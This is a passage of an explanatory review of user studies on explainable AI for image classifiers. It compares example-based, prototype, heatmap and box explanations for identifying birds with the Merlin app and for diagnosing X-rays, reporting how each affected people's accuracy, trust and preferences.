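| Classifier and explanation | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | People's accuracy | Model alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 87.4% | 87.5% |
| Plain neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 87.4% | 86.7% |
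| EMD-Corr, matching patches | 84.9% | 50.3% | 67.6% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| CHM-Corr, matching patches | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 85.5% | 86.3% |

(The 96.3% and 50.3% are calculated from the other published figures.)

People shown matching patches rejected more wrong labels than people given no explanation, while people shown plain neighbours rejected fewer. But each classifier had its own images and mistakes, so some of these differences may come from the images. The fairest comparison is with groups who saw the same kind of neighbours from EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr without the boxes. The boxes significantly raised accuracy, from 64.1% to 67.6% for EMD-Corr and from 65.7% to 69.7% for CHM-Corr.

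The boxes made no significant difference on ImageNet. People shown no explanation did best there, at 81.6%, while the groups shown neighbours scored between 75.8% and 78.9%. This seems to contradict the 2021 result, but the 2021 study used one classifier throughout, so its groups judged the same set of images.

The team condition kept the model's confident answers and had people judge only the rest. Averaged over the four classifiers, this beat the model alone by 2.1 percentage points on ImageNet but by only 0.02 points on birds. Nguyen and colleagues present the ImageNet gain as a first for image classification. The gain came from giving people only the uncertain cases. The explanations don't seem to have caused it, since ResNet-50 without explanations had the highest team accuracy on both datasets.

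### Neighbours from several probable classes

If neighbours mislead people by leaving out similar species, the display could include those species. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows one neighbour from each of the network's most probable classes. The walker would see the most similar wren beside the most similar dunnock.

The method also uses these neighbours to correct the network's predictions. A second network, the comparator, estimates how likely it is that two photographs show the same class, and the method multiplies this estimate by the first network's confidence in that class. Suppose the first network gives 0.50 to wren and 0.40 to dunnock, and the comparator gives 0.3 to the wren neighbour and 0.9 to the dunnock neighbour. The new scores are 0.15 and 0.36, so the prediction changes to dunnock. Rescoring the ten most probable classes this way raised accuracy on the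 200 bird species from 85.8% to 88.6%, but made classification about seven times slower.

Sixty laypeople then judged the corrected predictions, about half of which had the wrong label. One group saw five neighbours from the predicted class, and the other saw one from each of the five most probable classes.

| | Five neighbours from the predicted class | One neighbour from each of five classes |
|---|---|---|
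| Right labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.6% | 64.6% |

The rival classes more than doubled the share of wrong labels that people rejected. They made people doubt more of the right labels too, but people also became better at telling right labels from wrong ones. The gap between the shares of right and wrong labels that they accepted grew from 13 to 29 percentage points.

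Whether this helps in practice depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If people behaved the same way when 88.6% of the labels were right, showing the rival classes would lower their accuracy from about 83% to 76%. It would raise their accuracy only if the classifier were right less than about 71% of the time. Accepting every label would give 88.6% accuracy, better than either group. The format may still be worthwhile where a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary doubt, or for images the classifier labels with low confidence. The study had no group without examples, so it can't show whether either display was better than the label alone.

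### Which explanations people prefer

The strongest evidence of enthusiasm for examples comes from a crowd study presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2020. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, showed 455 people a prediction with two kinds of explanation and asked which explained it better. They collected 4,970 answers about images, text, audio and heartbeat recordings. For images, these are the shares of comparisons that each method won:

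| Explanation | Chosen when available |
|---|---|
| Similar training images | 89.6% |
| Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM | 50.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% |
| Gradient map | 39.4% |
| Anchor, which shows a set of patches sufficient for the prediction | 38.9% |
| SHAP | 33.7% |

People also preferred examples for audio and heartbeats, but for text they preferred LIME's highlighted words. The image test used ten everyday categories, such as ships, so a matching picture was easy to recognise.

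These choices are weak evidence of whether examples help people make decisions. Participants didn't have to use an explanation to find a mistake, and a row of similar ships makes any prediction of "ship" look reasonable. Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that heatmaps lost partly because they highlighted things people thought irrelevant, such as the sky around an aeroplane. If the classifier used the sky, participants were penalising the heatmap for revealing a shortcut. Of the four classifiers in the 2022 bird experiment, participants rejected wrong labels least often with the one that showed plain neighbours, the kind of example people had liked so much.

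Showing training images also creates a privacy risk that heatmaps avoid. The risk matters more for a hospital that shows physicians example X-rays than for an app that identifies birds.

### Choosing better examples

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the view that the choice of examples matters. Ford and Keane tested 98 people on handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. Participants saw 36 digits, half of them misclassified, each with three training images from the predicted class. For one group, COLE-HP picked the most similar images. For the other, a new method called FGNS picked images by a different rule, preferring the training images *N* with the smallest loss:

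*L*(*N*) = Σ ‖*M*ᵢ ⊙ (*N* − *P*)‖²

*P* is the class's typical digit, computed as the median of each pixel over the training images. Each mask *M*ᵢ keeps only one region that matters for recognising the class, and ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The formula uses only the predicted class of the digit being explained, so FGNS favours typical examples over ones similar to that digit.

People shown typical examples were right in 70% of their judgements, compared with 65% for people shown similar ones, and took 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7. They rated wrong labels as less correct (2.49 against 2.83 on a five-point scale) but rated right labels almost the same (4.33 against 4.35). Unlike the rival classes in the bird experiment, typical examples therefore helped people notice errors without making them doubt correct labels. The groups' ratings of helpfulness, trust and satisfaction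 didn't differ significantly. Kannada digits are much simpler than photographs of birds, and this experiment also had no group that worked without examples.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that an unfaithful explanation can still improve decisions, and this applies to examples too. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive text, in which some people saw two nearest neighbours and others saw LIME heatmaps or randomly highlighted words. All three, even the random highlighting, improved people's decisions.

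Similar examples also leave the reader to work out how the remaining differences affect the prediction. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for tables of numbers with a method borrowed from estate agents. The explanation starts with a similar house, changes one attribute at a time until it matches the house being valued, and shows how the model's price changes at each step. People estimated values more accurately with these adjustments than with unadjusted examples. The study didn't test images, but an equivalent for photographs would turn the similar photo of a dunnock into the walker's photo of a wren, one feature at a time, and show the classifier's score at each step.

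## Users of the Merlin bird identification app

Most participants in these bird experiments had no particular reason to care about birds. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed people who already used Merlin by choice. Merlin is a free phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The interviews show which explanations these users wanted and what for, but not whether the explanations would have helped.

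### Twenty birders and four mock-ups

The team chose 20 users whose knowledge of birds ranged from none to years of experience or bird-related work, and whose knowledge of AI ranged from none to working with it every day.

| | Little knowledge of AI | Some knowledge of AI | Work with or study AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beginners at birding** | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Some birding experience** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
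| **Very experienced with birds** | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In hour-long video interviews, participants saw three real identifications by Merlin. It had correctly named an evening grosbeak. It had mistaken a marsh wren for a house wren, as experienced birders also do. In the third case it had wrongly answered "ruby-throated hummingbird", a mistake no person would make. Participants then saw four explanations of each identification, in random order: a heatmap, similar training images, concept scores and prototypes.

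The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they designed these explanations themselves and told participants they were mock-ups. The study therefore measures how people perceive the formats, which depends partly on how well the researchers drew each one. It can't measure whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

### Reactions to the four formats

Some participants found the heatmaps fun or intuitive, a few strongly disliked them, and one thought they belonged in weather forecasts. Ten said the heatmaps were too coarse or uninformative, and "It's just highlighting the bird" was a common remark. A more detailed heatmap might have satisfied some of them, but not the three who wanted to know why the highlighted parts mattered.

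One participant did find something in a heatmap that seemed to explain Merlin's mistake. A marsh wren has a white eyebrow and a house wren doesn't, and the map had not highlighted the eyebrow. This is a sensible way to read a heatmap, but a real map that was unfaithful could have led the participant to the same conclusion.

Everyone found the similar images easy to understand, but eight participants found them uninformative. Merlin already shows reference photographs of the species it names, and two people preferred those because experts had selected them. Four others thought similar images would help them decide whether to trust an answer, since they could compare the birds themselves. Another participant warned that comparing images would not help beginners with species that differ only subtly, and it did not help laypeople judge dog breeds.

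People mostly liked the concept scores because birders also identify a bird by listing its features. One participant pointed out that a list makes mistakes easy to spot, such as red feathers listed for a bird that has none. But birders found concepts such as "long beak" and "white body" too general, and asked for terms like "rump" and "wingbars". Seven people wanted clearer numbers, and one of them asked whether a score of 1.7 was good. Four people found the format overwhelming or unattractive.

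Prototypes were the most popular format, and 14 of the 20 participants counted them among their favourites. Participants liked that prototypes broke the explanation into parts, as concepts did, and also marked each part on their own photograph. Their mostly minor complaints were that the display was cluttered, that some patches were ambiguous, and that some showed the feet, which distinguish very few species.

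Most of the paper's participants shared this preference, whatever their knowledge of AI. Prototypes were a favourite of six of the seven people who knew little about AI, five of the eight who knew something about it, and three of the five who worked with or studied it. The groups are too small to compare, but these results give little support to the idea that each audience needs its own format.

However, the popularity of prototypes is weak evidence that they would help. Crowd workers who saw real prototypes in the HIVE experiment still accepted many wrong predictions, and the parts that the model matches often look quite different to people. Users might like prototypes less after seeing strange matches for a few weeks.

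Two participants who knew about explainable AI asked whether the concept scores meant that the model recognised concepts first and then the bird, or whether a separate program had produced the scores afterwards. Another participant worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer would teach beginners the wrong bird.

### What the birders wanted explanations for

In a questionnaire, participants said they were curious about almost every aspect of Merlin's AI. When the interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, half said they wouldn't go far out of their way. One preferred not to know, so as not to "ruin the mystique". People were much more interested in information they could use, and they mentioned four uses for explanations:

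| Purpose | Participants who mentioned it | Formats that seem to suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding when to trust Merlin | 7 | Concepts or prototypes, which people can check part by part, and similar images for people who can see the differences |
| Learning to identify birds | 14 | Prototypes and concepts |
| Taking photographs that Merlin can identify | 4 | Counterfactual images or direct advice, neither of which the study included |
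| Giving feedback to the developers | 3 | Prototypes or similar images that users can correct |

These are counts of people who raised a purpose in conversation, so others may have agreed without saying so.

Users already had ways to check Merlin's answers. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper based on the same interviews, reports that they considered whether the species was common in the area, compared their photograph with the reference pictures, or asked other birders. Some ignored any answer they couldn't confirm. Three beginners said they couldn't judge whether Merlin was right. Two of them worked with or studied AI, so knowing how classifiers work evidently doesn't help much if you can't recognise the bird.

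A prototype might show such a beginner where to look, but the beginner would still have to know whether that feature distinguishes the species. Showing the model's confidence would be simpler, and eight participants asked for this before seeing any of the mock-ups. Users wouldn't need to know anything about birds to use it, but it would help only if Merlin's confidence matched its accuracy.

**Learning.** The most common purpose was to become a better birder. Participants saw Merlin as a teacher, and one pointed out that not everybody has access to a human teacher. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which explanations helped non-experts learn to tell birds apart, although each question offered only two species to choose from.

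Learning can conflict with the other purposes. Suppose Merlin recognised wrens partly by the ivy around them. A faithful explanation would highlight the ivy, which would help a user decide when to trust Merlin and help a developer fix it, but would teach a beginner nothing useful about wrens. An explanation that always pointed to the tail and eye stripe would teach the beginner but hide Merlin's reliance on ivy. Participants knew that Merlin might use different features from a human expert but weren't very concerned. One hoped it would reveal features that people had overlooked.

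Some users already tried to give Merlin better photographs. One chose photographs that showed the bird in profile and brightened the dark ones. Another wanted to know how to change a photograph to get a better result from Merlin. A counterfactual explanation could answer this by showing, for example, that the same wren photographed from the side gets a higher score. One participant objected that heatmaps and similar images wouldn't lead anyone to take a different picture. Kim and colleagues suggest learning from VizWiz, a system that answered blind people's questions about their photographs and told them how to adjust the lighting, framing and distance.

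Three people wanted to help Merlin's developers by giving feedback, and all three worked with or studied AI. One suggested letting users tap a prototype's box to report that it contained part of a tree instead of a bird. Another wanted to tell Merlin that a different example looked more like the bird in the photograph. Developers could use these corrections much as Enouen and Galhotra used people's choices to remove irrelevant concepts.

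Kim and colleagues propose combining prototypes with concepts for Merlin. The app would draw boxes around the matched parts of the user's photograph, and tapping a box would show the prototype and a short description, such as "white stripes across the folded wing". Scores would be optional. Birders and ordinary users would help choose the prototypes, leaving out dull ones such as feet.

This would probably be pleasant to use, but leaving out the feet could make the explanation less faithful. If the developers removed the foot prototypes from the model itself, the explanation would still be faithful, but the model might become less accurate. If they removed them only from the screen, users wouldn't see part of the evidence behind the prediction.

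### Sliders, labels and editable birds

Tapping a box to learn more is a simple form of interaction. Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, tested more elaborate ones on 24 people, six for each combination of high or low experience with birds and with machine learning. The team made 12 mock-ups by presenting heatmaps, concepts and prototypes in four ways:

| Presentation | What the reader can do |
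|---|---|
| Static | Look at the explanation |
| Filtering | Move a slider to show more or fewer of the important parts |
| Overlay | Hover over a part of the bird to see its name, or over a concept to see where it is |
| Counterfactual | Change up to six features, such as the colour of the wing, and see the new prediction and explanation |

Participants spent up to about two minutes exploring each mock-up, then named the parts of the bird that the explanation presented as most and least important. After trying all 12, they rated and ranked the four presentations.

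Merlin users significantly preferred overlays to static explanations, in general and for learning about a new species. They also found explanations easiest to connect to the photograph when they had overlays. The labels add names to a heatmap, which shows only where things are, and locations to a concept list, which only names them.

Counterfactuals overwhelmed half the participants. Six features with two options each make 64 possible birds, and one edit could change the picture, the prediction and the explanation at once. Most people coped by making one change at a time and undoing it before trying another. They did this in 61 of the 72 trials.

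Yet counterfactuals also cleared up some misunderstandings. Sixteen participants were confused by the static concept charts, which crossed out any concept missing from the photograph. Six of them edited the bird, watched the bars change, and so worked out what the charts meant. Some of this confusion came from the researchers' notation, and a clearer chart might have prevented it. Still, 20 of the 24 participants found counterfactuals useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general.

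In *How Do You Take Your Ice Cream?*, a master's thesis on the same study, Panigrahi (2025) breaks these reactions down by experience. Counterfactuals overwhelmed five of the six people who were new to both birds and machine learning. The six people who used them to clear up confusion all had experience with birds. With so few people in each group, this is only a hint, but it makes sense that people who know which features matter would choose more informative edits.

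The study compared people's opinions of the four presentations and doesn't report whether any of them led to more correct answers. Ratings of how hard it was to understand why the model had produced an explanation didn't differ significantly between the four. Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that people might keep editing a bird until the explanation matches what they already believed.

Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...*, measured how accurately people judged the labels given by CHM-Corr, the patch-matching bird classifier. Eighteen people with machine learning expertise made 1,400 decisions about whether its labels were correct, and half of the labels in the test set were wrong. Some saw a fixed explanation. Others could also choose which patches the classifier should use and see whether its answer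 changed, which they did about twice per photograph.

Interaction made almost no difference. People were right 73.6% of the time with it and 72.7% without it. They rejected 59.4% of the wrong labels with it and 60.1% without it.

Repeated mistakes may be one reason. People rejected the classifier's wrong answer only 52.6% of the time when it repeated that answer after they had redirected it, compared with 65.4% when it switched to the right one. Changing the patches may therefore help people test an answer if the answer changes, but a persistent mistake probably looks more convincing. The photographs in these two groups also differed, so some of the gap may come from how difficult the birds were to identify. The researchers add that most of the birds were large and clear, so people had little to gain by pointing the classifier elsewhere.

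### A format for each audience, or one that the reader adjusts?

A designer can choose one fixed explanation format for each audience in advance. This takes relatively little work, everyone in the audience sees the same thing, and researchers can test exactly what users will see. The Merlin interviews show the weakness of this approach. Merlin users would normally count as a single audience, but the participants had four different purposes for explanations, and three participants each mentioned three of the four.

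*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) argues that readers should be able to adjust an explanation themselves, which an interactive display doesn't allow if they can only click through explanations fixed in advance. In the paper's image example, LIME divides a photograph of a dog into patches that cut across its ears and tail. The reader merges the patches into meaningful parts and LIME then calculates how much each part matters, so the designer doesn't have to guess which parts the reader will care about.

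Sokol and Flach built Glass-Box, a prototype that explained a simple model's loan decisions. People could ask by voice or text why the model had refused a loan, rule out explanations that relied on details such as their age, or ask what would happen if one detail were different. The researchers collected informal comments from six AI experts and 11 visitors to a science festival. Many were satisfied and said the adjusted explanations gave them the information they wanted, while the default one had not. The researchers did not compare Glass-Box with a fixed explanation, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

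The paper describes several drawbacks. Glass-Box took a lot of engineering, and each new dataset would need its own annotations. Systems that combine several explanation methods can give contradictory answers. People also tended to apply an explanation of one case to similar cases where it might not hold. Each answer also reveals something about the model. For example, telling an applicant that being older than 25 would have changed the decision reveals an exact threshold. Someone who asks enough questions could copy the model or learn to game it. Limiting the number of questions or giving vaguer answers reduces this risk but makes the explanations less useful.

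The software could also adapt the explanation to each person. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, looked for personal traits that would justify this. They gave 149 people a classifier of offensive online comments, with the most important words highlighted. Only age and openness to new ideas were linked to how well people understood the system, with older people and more open people understanding it slightly less well. Gender, the other personality traits and previous experience with AI made no significant difference.

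This is a good reason not to design heatmaps for extroverts. It is weaker evidence against separate formats for developers and lay users, because few participants had much experience with AI. The study also used text explanations, and everyone saw the same kind, so it couldn't test whether different people do better with different formats.

The strongest evidence for letting readers direct the explanation comes from a study in which they could ask questions. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), Zhang, Yang and Li showed 120 people heatmaps and LIME explanations for three image classifiers. The classifiers gave identical answers to the same photographs, so participants had to use the explanations to decide which would be most accurate on new ones. Half then asked questions in a text chat with what they thought was an AI system, but a human expert wrote the replies. The other half spent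 15 minutes reading about the explanations.

The conversations significantly improved people's choice of classifier and their reported understanding, acceptance and trust. Reading improved none of these and made people less accepting of the explanations, so the benefit didn't come only from extra time with the material. But providing an expert for every user is expensive. A language model could now do much of this work, though it might give fluent reasons that have nothing to do with the classifier.

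An app can also combine fixed and adjustable explanations. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend a static view that makes sense on its own, with optional controls that allow a limited number of edits, one at a time. The static view matters because many people may never use the controls. In the sparrow experiment by Bogani and colleagues, about a third of the people who could correct the model's concepts never did, and many of the Merlin users didn't want to spend extra time working out what an explanation meant. Participants in the study by Panigrahi and colleagues used the controls in 214 of 216 trials, but they were there to try them out.

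## Physicians reading chest X-rays

Doctors reading chest X-rays have less time to explore an explanation than Merlin users do, and their mistakes can harm a patient. But they are trained to judge for themselves whether anything is wrong at a marked spot. Some hospitals already run commercial software that marks suspected abnormalities on every chest X-ray, so researchers can interview people who see such markings daily at work.

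### Boxes against example X-rays

A team led from Johns Hopkins University compared two explanation formats in an online experiment with 220 US physicians, published in 2024. Of these, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors also read chest X-rays but with less training. Participants had a median of three years in practice.

Each physician read eight cases. For each one, they saw a short clinical note and the X-ray, then advice from "ChestAId", which the researchers described as an AI tool about as good as an expert. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two, with a stated confidence between 65% and 94%. Physicians could accept, edit or reject the advice before giving their final diagnosis.

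One group saw boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supported the advice. The other group saw an example X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the patient's X-ray. The team called the boxes "local" explanations and the examples "global" ones, although both accompanied a single prediction. The examples are more like the nearest neighbours that misled people about dog breeds.

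ChestAId was fictional, and a panel of radiologists prepared its advice. Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the example X-rays. This let the researchers control which advice was wrong, but it also meant that the experiment tested both formats at their best. An attribution method might highlight a shoulder or a hospital tag, which a radiologist drawing a box would not do. The experiment could not test faithfulness, because there was no classifier for the explanations to describe.

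| | Boxes | Example X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

The difference between boxes and examples was statistically significant when the advice was right but not when it was wrong. Even if both estimates are taken at face value, accuracy would be higher with boxes for any usable system. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, boxes change accuracy by 7.5*p* − 2.5(1 − *p*) percentage points compared with examples, which is positive whenever *p* is above one quarter.

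The advantage of a box over an example varied between cases. When the advice was correct, 64% of physicians shown a box identified a rib fracture, compared with 46% of those shown an example. A box points to the small break in the rib, while an example from another patient shows what to look for but not where. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. For a pneumonia in the upper right lung, there was almost no difference.

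About three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong when the advice was wrong. The advice may not have caused all of these errors, because some of the cases were hard, and no group read the X-rays without advice for comparison. Physicians had to open the X-ray before seeing the advice, but they didn't have to commit to a diagnosis first, so the experiment can't show how many changed their minds.

### Expertise, confidence and "simple trust"

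When the advice was right, the benefit of boxes depended on the physician's specialty and the stated confidence. The table shows the odds of a correct diagnosis with boxes divided by the odds with examples, calculated from the published coefficients.

| | Stated confidence of 65–79% | Stated confidence of 80–94% |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and emergency physicians | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| Radiologists | 3.1 | 1.8 |

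Only the 5.1 and the 3.1 were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence particularly swayed the non-radiologists, and that radiologists were particularly sceptical of examples shown with low confidence.

The quality of the explanations may be another reason. The radiologists who prepared them made the boxes more precise and the examples more typical when the stated confidence was high. A physician who saw "90%" therefore also saw a better explanation than one who saw "70%", and the experiment can't separate the effect of the stated confidence from the effect of the explanation. The pattern is also clearer for non-radiologists, since the two figures for radiologists are fairly close.

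The team also introduced a measure called simple trust:

simple trust = percentage alignment with the advice / seconds spent considering it

A physician who fully adopts the advice after 10 seconds scores 10, and one who takes 25 seconds scores 4. A physician who moves away from the advice gets a negative score. Boxes produced higher scores than examples, whether the advice was right or wrong.

Faster agreement alone doesn't show simple trust, which the researchers describe as "reliance without verification". A box around one rib makes checking quicker, and a physician who looks there, sees the fracture and agrees has verified the advice. Physicians also agreed faster with wrong advice, which is more worrying. But the boxes didn't clearly lower accuracy in those cases, so they may have sped up mistakes that physicians would have made anyway.

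The physicians rated the advice about equally useful in either format, although one format led to more correct diagnoses.

The experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation. In 2023, Gaube and colleagues compared correct advice with and without an explanation. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in their study, marking the X-ray improved the accuracy of 117 internal and emergency physicians (*p* = 0.042), while the improvement among 106 radiologists was not significant (*p* = 0.12). These results are too close to establish a difference between the groups, though it makes sense that people with less training gain more from being shown where to look.

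### Heatmaps that revealed a biased model

The wrong advice in the ChestAId experiment followed no pattern, but a classifier that relies on a shortcut makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. An explanation might help a doctor notice the pattern. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

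The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. The first two cases came without AI. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

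One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, as Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university. Another linked heart failure to being overweight. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The biased models' heatmaps showed the flaw about as well as a heatmap can, since they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density or, according to Axios, body fat.

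| | Accuracy | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model and heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model and heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased models hurt physicians' performance much more than the standard model helped it, and heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost. That small recovery could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the heatmaps' effect ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is slightly too strong, because the interval rules out a full recovery but not a modest benefit.

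The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison with the baseline. This doesn't weaken the comparison between clinicians with and without heatmaps, because clinicians were randomly assigned to see them or not.

Nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone has to work out that the model is responding to its density, that density indicates age, and that the model is using age in place of signs of pneumonia. Someone who has never heard of shortcuts has little reason to make these inferences. These clinicians were also trying to diagnose patients and saw only three biased predictions each, whereas the people who discovered the husky and wolf shortcut had studied heatmaps to work out the classifier's rule.

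The researchers suggest that training might help, or that text might work better than images. A sentence such as "this prediction depends mainly on the patient's age" would save the clinician some steps. But a system could write that sentence only if someone had already discovered the shortcut, and then it would be better to fix the model.

### Two 2026 studies that disagree about heatmaps

Doctors' opinions of heatmaps differ sharply between two recent studies. For *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 people, about 15% of them medical students and the rest physicians. They rated eight explanation formats, and the bare diagnosis without one, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are some of the average ratings:

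| | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

The heatmap did worse than no explanation on everything except completeness. A box with a written report came first on all four questions, probably because the report names the finding and the box shows where it is. This format also matches how radiologists already write reports and mark images.

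The participants also judged one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each format. Across the formats, half of the participants trusted the incorrect diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most incorrect answers, but even with the box and report, 32% of the answers were incorrect and another 20% were partly incorrect. People may therefore miss the AI's errors even with a format they prefer.

The survey tested how the formats looked more than the explanations themselves. Wagner and Schlippe took the examples from several datasets and systems, and sometimes paired an image with a report from another collection. One sample report described a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), although the diagnosis shown with it was atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung). The samples also used different diagnoses for different formats, so some of the differences in accuracy may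 come from the cases. The speed ratings are opinions, because nobody timed the participants.

In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand. Both groups considered heatmaps and confidence levels essential. One radiologist said the heatmap boosted his confidence because he could see what the AI had seen. Another cared mainly about the heatmap and only a little about the confidence level.

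The physicians also had complaints, mostly about presentation. Radiologists wanted to switch the heatmap on and off over the original image, and they wanted each highlighted area labeled with its finding. One found it annoying to have a separate heatmap for every tiny finding. Some also wanted to know why the AI had reached its conclusion, which a heatmap alone doesn't explain.

Experience is one plausible reason for the disagreement. In the survey, 63% of participants disagreed that they had experience with AI-based diagnosis, and only 12% specialised in radiology. All the Thai radiologists had used such systems daily for four years and read an average of about 31 chest X-rays a day. They had learned their software's common errors, such as mistaking nipple shadows or heart monitor leads for disease. A new user lacks that knowledge when interpreting a highlighted area. However, the interviewers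 recruited only radiologists with at least three years of use, which excluded anyone who had tried the software and given up.

The word "heatmap" may also have meant different things in the two studies. The survey's heatmap showed which image features mattered to a neural network's classification. The Thai radiologists described systems designed to detect or locate abnormalities. In such systems, the coloured area can be part of the result, marking the location of a possible lesion.

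*Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* by Shin, Lee and colleagues (2023) describes one such system in South Korea. Its newer version outlines each suspected lesion and labels it with an abbreviation for the finding and a score. This is close to a box with a very short report, the kind of combination that Wagner and Schlippe's participants liked best. Of the 91 doctors who completed the Korean survey, 69.2% said they mainly consulted the lesion's location, while 49.5% chose the overall abnormality score. So daily users elsewhere also value being shown where to look, provided the system is good at finding lesions.

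Among the Korean doctors, 59% of the clinicians preferred a colour heatmap, while 9 of the 13 radiologists preferred greyscale, perhaps because it hides less of the X-ray underneath.

The survey is better evidence of which format doctors prefer, because participants saw the alternatives and could compare them. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong did not show their interviewees a common interface or make them choose between a heatmap and a labelled box. They also mentioned heatmaps, confidence information and ways to report errors in their questions, which makes it less surprising that participants called the first two essential. The interviews are more informative about how doctors use these formats at work.

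Several of the Thai radiologists said they read the X-ray first, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the AI, and then look again wherever the two differ. The routine is sensible, but the interviews don't show how consistently they follow it or whether it catches the AI's errors. The physicians in the ChestAId experiment also looked at the X-ray first, yet when the advice was wrong, most of their diagnoses were wrong too. Writing down a diagnosis before seeing the advice might protect physicians from wrong advice better than just looking at the X-ray first.

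### Radiographers and switched decisions

Two experiments recorded radiographers' answers before and after they saw the AI's output. Radiographers take X-rays, and in the UK some with extra training, called reporting radiographers, also write the diagnoses. Both experiments used Grad-CAM heatmaps on X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders instead of chests.

The first, *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* by Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), involved 12 reporting radiographers. When they thought an X-ray showed an abnormality, they fully agreed with the heatmap's location 22.2% of the time and completely disagreed 45.8% of the time. Yet their majority diagnosis matched the AI's on 26 of 30 examinations. A network can evidently give the right answer even when its heatmap highlights an area an expert considers normal.

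The more a heatmap agreed with the radiographers' own reading, the more they trusted the AI. This is trust based on plausibility, not faithfulness.

The AI almost never changed the physicians' minds. In 216 decisions, they said they would switch twice and might switch 35 times. The AI usually agreed with them, so they had few reasons to switch. The researchers used the participants' majority diagnosis as the correct answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether switching would have helped.

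*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers judged images alone, then with a heatmap, and then with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The AI had performed well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations, which came from real hospital patients.

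| | Images alone | With heatmap | With AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Heatmaps made almost no difference overall, but on examinations with an abnormality, accuracy fell significantly after people saw the heatmap, from 65.9% to 57.6%. It then rose to 72.4% after they saw the AI's diagnosis. The order of presentation may partly explain the drop. People saw the heatmap before they knew the AI's answer, so they couldn't tell whether a bright area marked a fracture or a region the network had used to classify the arm as healthy.

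Students said that the heatmap changed their minds 23.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points after all the feedback, compared with 4.3 for the qualified group. The two groups gained about equally when the AI was right, by 13.0 and 14.7 points. Experience seems to have helped people resist bad advice without making them ignore good advice, though the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant.

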